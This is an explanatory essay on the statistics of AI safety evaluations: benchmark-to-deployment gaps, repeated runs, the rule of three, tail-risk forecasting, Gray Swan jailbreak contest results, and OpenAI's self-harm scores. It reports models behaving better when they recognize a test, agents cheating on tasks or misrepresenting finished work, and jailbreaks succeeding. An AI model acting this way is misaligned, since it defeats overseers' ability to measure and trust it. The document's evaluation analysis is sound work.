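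Multiplying a test's failure rate by a base rate assumes that the system fails equally often on the corresponding messages in ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a test can't establish this by itself. A system might pass every kind of request in the test but fail on a kind that users often send and the test hardly includes. Its test results would look the same with or without this weakness, so a reader needs a separate reason to think that the test requests resemble the ones users send.

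Kaur also compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages from real users. On a measure based on shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real messages. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same result. But most of those users were not trying to do harm, and Kaur notes that the benchmarks might resemble real attacks much more closely. There is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

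Companies can make a more direct comparison with their own traffic. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared failure rates in real use with those on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The results for GPT-5.4 include these:

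| Category | Failure rate on the test | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

In the test, the model failed on violence two and a half times as often as on sexual content, but in real use it produced eight times as many failures on sexual content as on violence. The test was still somewhat informative, since the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.78 across all nine categories with both figures. But no single conversion factor would turn the test rates into real-use rates, because the test's failure rate is more than 1,200 times the real-use rate for violence and about 61 times the real-use rate for sexual content.

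Different base rates could explain much of that, because the right-hand column counts failures among all replies, including replies to harmless requests such as those for recipes. They can't explain the last two rows, since a failure rate of zero gives no failures at any base rate. Either users sent kinds of requests that weren't in the test, or the test was too small to catch a rare failure, or the grader made mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would by itself produce 10 false failures per 100,000 harmless replies.

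Challenging Prompts was also a poor guide to whether a new model was better or worse than the last one. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the real failure rate for a category had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction in 7 of them, barely better than chance. Three of the six errors were on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it could not predict any change.

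Their alternative is to simulate a release. They take conversations from an older model's traffic, cut each one off after a user message, have the new model write the next reply, and grade it. This predicted the right direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases, but it was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would not change did about as well overall, and the simulation estimated that one misbehavior would occur in 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2.

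Outsiders can't see a company's traffic, but they can run the same simulation on public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. For three GPT-5 models, the resulting failure rates were on average within about a factor of three of the real ones. Simulating replies is a better use of WildChat than multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by a base rate, because the failures come from messages that people really sent. The method worked badly for misbehavior connected with agent tasks, such as misrepresenting finished work, where the errors were about 37 times larger. WildChat ended in May 2024, and most of its conversations are short and involve no tools.

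### Models that recognize a test

A model can also respond differently to the same request if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of simulated ones. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) likewise found that leading models from several companies can tell tests from real use well above chance.

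Recognition would matter a great deal if models behaved better when they noticed a test. Suppose a model recognizes half of a benchmark's items as test items, and fails 10 percent of those and 30 percent of the others. It scores 80, but in real use, where it doesn't suspect a test, it fails 30 percent of the time. If it recognizes 99 percent of the items, the other 1 percent can change the score by at most one point, so an 80 would be almost no evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks a request is real.

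It is less clear whether models do behave differently when they recognize a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes two earlier experiments, one by OpenAI with the evaluator Apollo Research and one by Anthropic, in which misbehavior increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites work suggesting that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

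These findings needn't conflict. A model may identify a test when asked, yet not consider whether it is being tested while answering an ordinary question. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included mentions of an alignment test in 26.8 percent of runs designed to elicit scheming, and in none of the runs on math and coding tests. The effect is probably largest on tests of deception and sabotage, and smaller on a plain request for drug recipes, which a model would have reason to refuse whether or not it was being tested.

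*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. This problem may be impossible to remove from some tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a model that knows roughly how companies use it has good reason to be suspicious of a high-stakes task that nobody would really give it.

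When a system recognizes that it is being tested, it looks safer than it is in ordinary use. Unusually hard test prompts have the opposite effect, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Does a low base rate excuse a high failure rate?

Even if only one message in 2,000 is dangerous, a failure rate of 20 percent can produce many failures in a large service. If users send 100 million messages a day, 50,000 are dangerous and the system fails on 10,000 of them. If one failure in 100,000 contributed to a death, that would be about 36 deaths a year.

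The average over all messages is also the wrong figure for the people most at risk. Someone who tells a chatbot about a plan for suicide faces the 20 percent failure rate, and gains nothing from the fact that other users were asking about spreadsheets. Nor is the base rate fixed. If a way of getting dangerous help works, people can publish it and others will copy it, so the failure itself makes such requests more common. (A determined attacker can also keep trying, which raises the chance of success above the rate for one attempt.)

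A system with a perfect score on a small test could still fail many times a day at this scale. If a system passes all 520 prompts in a test the size of AdvBench, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, by Kaur's calculation. At that rate, 50,000 dangerous messages a day would produce 285 failures.

Kaur also shows how the required evidence grows with the harm a mistake would do. Suppose a regulator thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent, and that releasing the worse system would do 100 times as much harm as delaying the better one. Release is then justified only after the system handles 915 independent prompts without a failure. If the two possible rates are 0.01 percent and 0.005 percent, the test needs about 92,000 prompts, far more than any of the eight benchmarks in Kaur's review contains.

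Two methods estimate the risk of very rare failures with fewer queries than direct testing would need. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful reply, and uses the way the highest of those probabilities grow with the number of queries to forecast the risk from up to 1,000 times as many. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a copy of the model altered to give harmful replies more often. Each harmful reply counts as $p/q$ of a failure, where $p$ is the original model's probability of writing it and $q$ is the altered copy's. If the copy writes a certain reply once in ten tries and the original would write it once in a million, it counts as 0.00001 of a failure. Both methods can estimate rarer failures on the kinds of request a test includes, but neither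 can reveal failures on a kind that the testers never thought of.

The developer's argument has some merit when the failures are mild. Suppose stricter training would halve the 20 percent failure rate, preventing 5 failures per 100,000 messages, but would also make the system refuse another 0.1 percent of harmless messages. That would add about 100 needless refusals, or 20 for each failure prevented. This is probably too many if the failures are rude jokes.

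## Does every case fail a fifth of the time, or does a fifth of cases always fail?

Two systems can score 80 percent on the same 1,000 items and fail in different ways. Suppose one has a 20 percent chance of failing any item on each attempt, while the other always fails the same 200 items and passes the rest. If a tester runs every item once, each system will fail about 200, and the results won't show which system is which.

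The difference appears when somebody tries an item again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the erratic system fails an item at least once in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

The consistent system still fails on only 20 percent of items, however often anyone tries them. Real systems probably lie somewhere in between, like the mixed system in the last column, which always fails 10 percent of items, fails another 20 percent half the time and never fails the rest:

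| Attempts at each item | Erratic: items failed at least once | Consistent | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% | 30% |

### What repeated runs reveal

Running the whole test twice is enough to tell these systems apart. On 1,000 items, the erratic system's two results will differ on about 320 items, the mixed system's on about 100, and the consistent system's on none. In general, if a system fails item $i$ with probability $p_i$, its two results on that item differ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. The average over all items is

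$$\text{share of items that change} = 2\,[F(1-F) - V],$$

where $F$ is the overall failure rate and $V$ is the variance of $p_i$ across items. At a score of 80, this share can be anything from 32 percent, if every item is equally risky, to zero, if the system always does the same thing on each item. A publisher could therefore tell readers a good deal by running every item twice and printing one more number.

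Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, across four settings of temperature (the amount of randomness in the replies). A grader classed each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one verdict. Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.3 percent of the time, which is close to a score of 80. In five runs at the highest temperature, the verdict on its replies changed for 23.6 percent of requests. If it had failed every request a fifth of the time, the verdict would have changed for about 67 percent, so Llama was much closer to a system that always fails the same fifth of requests.

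The variation also depended on the subject. Of the requests for copyrighted material, 89 percent got the same verdict in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. A single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from many runs 92.5 percent of the time. These are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 1.0 and 4.3 percent of verdicts changed from run to run at that setting. Computers process requests in batches, and a different batch can cause a tiny rounding difference that changes one word and then everything after it.

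Small changes like these can reverse a comparison. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two runs of the same four versions of a model on 200 prompts, again without deliberate randomness. One version gave 3 percentage points more unsafe replies than the baseline in one run and 5.5 points fewer in the other. The researchers had the grader judge the saved replies from the run with the 5.5-point gap five more times, and the version still came out 4.5 points below the baseline. They could see how unreliable the comparison was only by generating new replies.

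Thousands of repetitions can reveal failures that a few would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, and at least one harmful reply to 74 percent when each was asked 10,000 times. The share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B and from 1.6 to 63.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

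These shares may be too high, because a grader's false alarms add up over 10,000 replies, as they do in attack tests that allow many attempts. A researcher who collects this many replies needs people to check the flagged ones.

### Retrying and choosing the weak cases

Whether the erratic or the consistent system is safer depends on what its users do. Suppose the items are harmful requests and a failure means that the system helps:

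| What the user does | Chance of getting help from the erratic system | From the consistent system |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one random request once | 20% | 20% |
| Makes the same random request ten times | 89% | 20% |
| Makes ten different random requests | 89% | 89% |
| Copies a request that worked for somebody else | 20% | 100% |

The consistent system is better against someone who keeps repeating one request. It is much worse once somebody publishes a request that works, because everyone who copies it will succeed, but its developer can find the weak cases in testing and fix them. The erratic system has no particular weak cases to fix, but its developer may be able to average out its errors. Running an erratic content filter three times and taking the majority verdict reduces its failure rate from 20 to about 10 percent, while a consistent filter doesn't improve because it gives the same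 verdict each time.

Retrying is also cheap. The security company Irregular reports in *When Success Rates Mislead* that a leading model solved one of its hacking challenges in only 1.7 percent of runs. At \$3.81 a run, each success took about 59 runs and cost about \$224, so the low success rate is less reassuring than it sounds. But retries only help someone who can recognize a success, which is easy when a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't, and much harder with a chemical recipe.

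### Long tasks

Failures also accumulate over the steps of a task. If an agent has an independent 80 percent chance of getting each step right, it gets all ten steps right only about 11 percent of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). A system that always fails the same fifth of cases does no better if the steps are randomly selected items, because at least one of them will probably be a case it fails. If all ten steps are the same kind of item, that system gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, and it completes 80 percent of tasks.

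Suppose another agent completes 80 percent of ten-step tasks without an unsafe action. If its steps are independent, it would safely complete only about 11 percent of 100-step tasks, because each is as long as ten of the shorter ones. An 80 percent score on short tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how safely an agent would act over hours of work.

The steps in a real task are often not independent. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may go wrong at every later step, so its failures are concentrated in a few tasks and more tasks have no failures than the formula implies. An agent may also rescue a task by noticing a mistake and undoing it. It can do this with a wrong entry in a spreadsheet, but some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending somebody's medical records to a stranger.

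### Gray Swan's public challenge

People who enter public attack competitions retry constantly and look for weak cases, and the prize money gives them good reason to. Gray Swan's relaunched red teaming contest includes \$300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

From November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people took part in Gray Swan's latest challenge and made 5.7 million attempts, each a single message. Of these, 2.8 percent succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Yet 1,179 participants, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once.

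Only 2.8 percent of attempts succeeded, and all of those successes came from 26 percent of participants. These 1,179 participants averaged about 133 successes each, while the rest had none. Repeated attempts alone don't explain this split. If every attempt had an independent 2.8 percent chance of success, 26 percent of participants would have succeeded after about 11 attempts each. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts, so virtually all of them would have succeeded at least once.

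The attempts were clearly far from independent. Some participants were probably much more skilled than others, some may have sent only a few messages, and anyone who found a weak case could return to it. The totals show that a per-attempt rate can't be converted into a per-person rate without knowing how the successes are distributed, though not how much each of these factors contributed. An earlier Gray Swan competition had a similar lesson for developers. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

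Gray Swan's tracker also publishes results from the company's own benchmarks. For chemical and biological misuse, it reports the "chance of a break within one attempt." On chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break would be 13 percent for Astra and 44 percent for Neon. The real chance could be much lower for someone who repeats a failed approach, and much higher for someone who already knows an approach that works.

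The rate of cheating on ordinary tasks is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0 percent could come from cheating in 8 percent of the runs of every scenario, or from always cheating in two scenarios and never in the other 23. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario. A company whose work resembles that scenario would face a failure rate of 20 percent, so it needs the results for each scenario as well as the average.

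### What zero observed failures shows

Sometimes a system passes every trial. If its true failure rate is $F$, it has a chance of $(1-F)^n$ of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $F$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that passes 100 trials could still have a failure rate of about 3 percent, and one that passes 3,000 could have a rate of 0.1 percent. Kaur's limit of 0.57 percent for 520 prompts is an instance of the rule. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

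Repeated runs of a few scenarios provide less evidence than the same number of runs on separate scenarios. Suppose a developer runs ten scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures. If the system is erratic, with the same failure rate on every scenario, these are 1,000 independent trials and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. If the system is consistent, the repeats add nothing and there are only ten trials. The exact bound is then 26 percent, so the system might always fail on a quarter of the scenarios the developer could have written. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to roughly 33 independent ones, and the bound is about 9 percent.

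*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually write more scenarios, or at least more versions of each, before adding runs, unless a single scenario is so dangerous that its own failure rate matters.

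Runs can also be related because they share a test set-up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the computers alone can change coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. If the set-up of a safety test happens to make a dangerous action crash, a thousand runs could all come out clean for that reason. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, which would be wrong for any customer whose set-up doesn't cause the crash.

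### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

By the rule of three, a developer would need three million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Jones and colleagues instead forecast such rare failures from the probability that each query produces a certain harmful reply. That probability can be tiny but still measurable for a query that the model refuses in every trial.

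Their method converts each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and looks only at the ten highest scores in the test. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest values of many quantities thin out in a regular way. If that holds here, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten points and extend it to estimate the riskiest query in a much larger set.

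For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. That tenfold increase in queries divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line stays straight, every further tenfold increase will also divide it by 1.5. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have about a 0.2 percent chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 1.7 percent chance.

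Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72 percent across all the test and deployment sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

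Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time. That is useful, but it would be weak evidence for releasing a model that might help somebody make a nerve agent.

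The method can also estimate the chance that at least one of many queries produces a harmful reply:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This is the compounding formula from the start of the section, with a separate probability for each query. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 10,000 queries that each have a 0.03 percent chance of failure, it is about 95 percent.

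The forecasts assume that users' queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that users don't change their requests in response to the model's behavior. Participants in Gray Swan's challenge had good reason to change theirs. The experiments covered increases of at most a factor of 1,000, but a large service may receive millions of times as many queries as a test contains, and it is unknown whether the line stays straight that far. The line also depends on only ten points, so a different sample of test queries can move the forecast considerably.

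Later work tries to remove some of these limits. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates the probability of any harmful reply, rather than of one specific sentence, and uses those estimates to predict the average and highest risk on new queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting method to agents and trains them so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst result on a large one. This makes the worst result easier to predict, but not necessarily less harmful.

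A developer can also search directly for the worst failures, but finding one doesn't show how often it would happen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RareTrap, a method that searches for extreme cases and estimates how likely they are under a chosen distribution of prompts. The researchers used it on 12 models to study replies that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. Resource use is much easier to measure than harmful advice because a computer can count it without a grader's judgment.

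## How would one read a published rise from 77 to 91 percent?

In October 2025, OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The older version, released on August 15, complied with the company's "desired behaviors" 77 percent of the time, and the newer one, released on October 3, did so 91 percent of the time (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Each was released as ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI has replaced the default several times since, so the scores don't describe today's models. They still make a good exercise because OpenAI also published clinicians' judgments and estimates from real traffic.

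A rise from 77 to 91 percent can sound modest or dramatic depending on how it is reported. The score rose by 14 points, the share of compliant replies rose by 18 percent, and the share of failures fell by 61 percent, from 23 to 9. In a May 2026 update on sensitive conversations, OpenAI wrote that safe-response performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%." If this refers to the share of safe replies, that share could have risen from 40 to 60 percent, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60 to 90 percent, which would cut them by three-quarters.

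### Could the gap be luck?

With 1,000 independent conversations, the 14-point rise has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, so the interval runs from roughly 11 to 17 points. The two versions probably answered the same conversations, so their results could be paired. The margin would then be between 2.2 points, if the newer version fixed 140 failures and introduced none, and 3.4 points, if it fixed all 230 failures and introduced 90 new ones.

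The interval would be wider if some of the conversations were related. But even if the 1,000 conversations were ten variants each of 100 scenarios, and each version always passed or failed all ten variants together, the margin would be about 10 points. That is smaller than the 14-point rise, so the newer version did do better on this test.

The size of the relative fall is less certain. Sampling error alone gives an interval of about 51 to 69 percent. OpenAI also seems to have dropped decimals instead of rounding. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the announcement, lists 50.7 and 97.6 percent for a test that the announcement gives as 50 and 97. If OpenAI also dropped the decimals from the self-harm figures, the measured fall could be anything from 59 to 65 percent.

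### How the conversations were chosen

OpenAI selected the conversations for their "high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses" and warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A test like this leaves room for scores to rise, but it can exaggerate improvement if the builders built it from the older model's failures.

Suppose two models each fail 10 percent of a large pool of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. A tester draws 850 conversations at random and adds 150 that the older model always fails. The older model fails $85 + 150 = 235$ and scores 76.5 percent, while the newer one fails about 100 and scores about 90 percent. Adding conversations that the older model fails can therefore produce almost the entire published rise, even if the newer model is no better.

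Two versions of GPT-5 surely shared many weaknesses, so the effect must have been smaller than this. The effect also depends on which models the test builders used to find the hard cases, and OpenAI didn't name them. If they used GPT-4o, an older model, the August version of GPT-5 was not at a particular disadvantage.

A later example shows how large the effect can be. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent of a set of high-risk biology jailbreaks and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 percent. OpenAI explains that it expected the low scores because attacker programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. As a precaution, OpenAI usefully had half the prompts written by an attacker it had not used in training. This checks whether Astra learned more than the particular attacks in its training data, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

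### What the grader counted

An automated grader scored the replies against OpenAI's taxonomy, a detailed guide that describes these conversations and the ideal and undesired replies. To pass, a reply had to meet several safety conditions. If there were five, a model that met each one independently 95 percent of the time would pass about 77 percent of the conversations, and a model that met each one 98 percent of the time would pass about 90 percent. The published rise could therefore reflect a fairly small improvement on each condition.

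OpenAI didn't publish the grader's error rates. If they were the same for both versions, a grader that misses failures leaves the relative fall unchanged, since it hides the same share of failures in each. False alarms matter more. With a false-alarm rate $f$, the true fall in failures is

$$\frac{0.23-0.09}{0.23-f}.$$

At $f=0$ this is 61 percent, and at $f=0.05$ it is 78 percent. In the second case, more than half of the newer version's misses would be acceptable replies that the grader wrongly failed.

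The improvement would be smaller than it looks if the grader caught fewer of the newer version's failures. That could happen because OpenAI uses the taxonomies both to teach its models and to measure them. A model might learn to mention a crisis line in every reply, and the grader might pass some bad replies because they mention one. If the grader caught 90 percent of the August version's failures but only 60 percent of the October version's, and raised no false alarms, the true failure rates would be 25.6 and 15 percent, a fall of 41 percent.

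### Would clinicians give the same verdicts?

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, though not to check the 91 percent figure. Two clinicians judging the same response agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time.

By the ceiling formula for contested items, nobody's verdicts on such responses could match those of a randomly chosen clinician more than 82 to 87 percent of the time, even with the most favorable spread of disagreement. With the least favorable spread, the limit would be 71 to 77 percent.

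The same limit applies to approval. If a randomly chosen clinician approved 91 percent of a model's replies, two clinicians would agree about those replies at least 84 percent of the time ($0.91^2 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.84$). If two clinicians agreed only 77 percent of the time, a randomly chosen clinician could approve at most 87 percent of the replies. A score of 91 percent therefore shows that the replies conformed to OpenAI's taxonomy, but it is much weaker evidence that clinicians would have approved of them.

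This argument has a gap, because the clinicians judged a different set of responses, including some from GPT-4o. If the October version wrote clearly better replies, clinicians might have agreed about them more often, which would raise the limit. OpenAI also gave one range for three subjects, without a separate figure for suicide. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on most other subjects, so the figure for suicide may be closer to the lower end of OpenAI's range.

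The clinicians also found that the new model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o. The grader's 61 percent is the drop in undesired answers since the August version of GPT-5, so the two figures don't show that the clinicians saw a smaller improvement. Suppose the clinicians objected to 40 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 19 percent of the new model's. If they would have objected to 30 percent of the August version's answers, the drop since August was about 36 percent, and if they would have objected to 50 percent, it was about 62 percent. OpenAI published neither the clinicians' actual rates nor any clinicians' score for the August version.

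The 52 percent reduction is also imprecise, because it comes from 630 responses. If half were from each model and clinicians objected to 40 percent of GPT-4o's, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 37 to 63 percent.

### From the test to ChatGPT's users

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A reader might multiply the second figure by the 9 percent failure rate and get 4.5 bad replies per 100,000 messages.

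That would be a mistake, mainly because the test conversations were much harder than typical ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the company's tests for sensitive situations as close to a "worst case." Most are very long conversations in which an earlier model has already responded badly and the new model has to recover. Suppose 5 percent of real messages about suicide are this hard, and the model fails on 9 percent of them but only 0.2 percent of the rest. Its overall failure rate on the subject is then 0.64 percent, which gives about 0.3 expected bad replies per 100,000 messages on all subjects, a fourteenth of the first estimate.

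The base rate is uncertain too. Signs of suicidal intent are so rare that most of a detector's flags can be false alarms, and a company that counted the flags would then overstate the rate. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares its detector to a medical test for a rare disease.

A relative fall is more likely to carry over than a failure rate, because many of the failures in ordinary use may come from hard conversations like those in the test. OpenAI estimated the fall in real traffic separately. For self-harm and suicide it was 65 percent, very close to the 61 percent on the test. The match is less close for the other two subjects in the same announcement:

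| Subject | Failures on the test, August and October versions | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% and 3% | 94% | about 80% |

In the other two subjects, failures fell by much more on the test than in real use, so the close match for self-harm may be partly a coincidence. OpenAI attributes the 65 percent fall in real use to the improved model together with additional safeguards, and it had begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so some of the fall might have happened without any change in the model. OpenAI gave no margin of error for the estimate and didn't publish the failure rate before or after, so a reader can't tell how many bad replies the change prevented.

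Still, the estimate is the best evidence that the improvement went beyond the test. A rise from 77 to 91 that came only from the choice of test conversations would not have reduced failures in real use.

### The same two versions, scored again

OpenAI published several self-harm scores for the October version on the same day. Besides the 91 percent, the announcement reported over 95 percent reliability on a set of long conversations. The addendum gave 93.3 percent for conversations about intent to self-harm and 89.0 percent for requests for instructions. A language model graded the tests in the addendum too, but only on whether a reply broke OpenAI's policy. The announcement's figures for mental health and emotional reliance match rows in the addendum, but the 77 and 91 don't, and OpenAI didn't explain how the self-harm tests are related.

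Sixteen days later, OpenAI published new scores for the same two versions alongside those for GPT-5.1:

| Self-harm test | Published | August version | October version | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 conversations | October 27 | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Intent | October 27 | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Instructions | October 27 | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| Intent | November 12 | 89.3% | 89.3% | none |
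| Instructions | November 12 | 85.8% | 94.3% | 60% |

In November, the improvement on intent had disappeared and the improvement on instructions had grown. On emotional reliance, the August version's score rose from 50.7 to 68.8 percent, although OpenAI was supposedly testing the same model. That 18-point change is larger than the 14-point rise from 77 to 91 percent. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve but didn't say what it had changed.

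Four of the five comparisons favor the October version, so it was probably better at handling self-harm. But the 61 percent fall in failures comes from one test on one date. On other tests of the same subject, the October version's advantage ranged from nothing to about the same amount.

### What OpenAI discloses now

OpenAI has continued to publish self-harm scores, and they have continued to move when the models should not have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, have two models in common. Both cards use a fixed test, which scores the last reply in a conversation, and a dynamic one, in which a simulated user responds to what the model says and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply:

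| Model and self-harm test | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, fixed | 88.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, fixed | 87.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, dynamic | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, dynamic | 91.3% | 83.9% |

In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1 percent on the dynamic test. That is 6 points higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant in the same table, though lower than a June version of that model, which scored 96.7. The original had scored 91.3 percent in May, so comparing Sol with that earlier figure would make the newer model look slightly worse. OpenAI now warns readers not to compare scores across cards, because policies, graders and test items all change. For the same reason, Sol's 93.4 percent on the fixed test doesn't show a 2-point gain over the 91 percent from October 2025. If OpenAI keeps adding cases that its latest models handle badly,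 scores can stay in the low nineties while the models improve a good deal.

The newer cards are better on statistics. Since May, OpenAI has disclosed that it uses a paired McNemar test, which looks only at the conversations that one model passed and the other failed, and checks whether they split more unevenly between the models than coin flips plausibly would. OpenAI doesn't give the number of items, but readers can sometimes infer it from the scores. Every extremism score in the May and August cards is a multiple of 1/53, so the extremism test probably has 53 items, and one reply changes the score by almost 2 points. Some self-harm scores differ by only 0.2 points, which implies a test of at least a few hundred conversations.

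OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) adds forecasts for ordinary use, made with the simulation method that Williams and colleagues had tested. It forecasts that 0.02 percent of all GPT-5.6 Sol replies would break the mental health policy, down from 0.03 percent for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI compared simulated results for GPT-5.5 with the model's real record, they typically differed by a factor of 1.2, and by more in rare categories. OpenAI didn't correct its significance tests for the number of categories, so at the threshold it used, testing ten unchanged categories would produce one false finding on average.

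These forecasts can't be combined with the base rates from October 2025, when OpenAI estimated that 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that were the base rate for the mental health policy, the forecasts would imply more bad replies than there were relevant messages. The two figures probably measure different things, because the policy also covers isolated delusions, the automatic labels are imprecise, and the users may have changed.

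A model can also score worse than its predecessor on a test without doing worse in real use. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but OpenAI found with high statistical confidence that it did better with real users. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the dynamic self-harm test three times as often as the June model, 9.9 percent against 3.3, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in its online trials.

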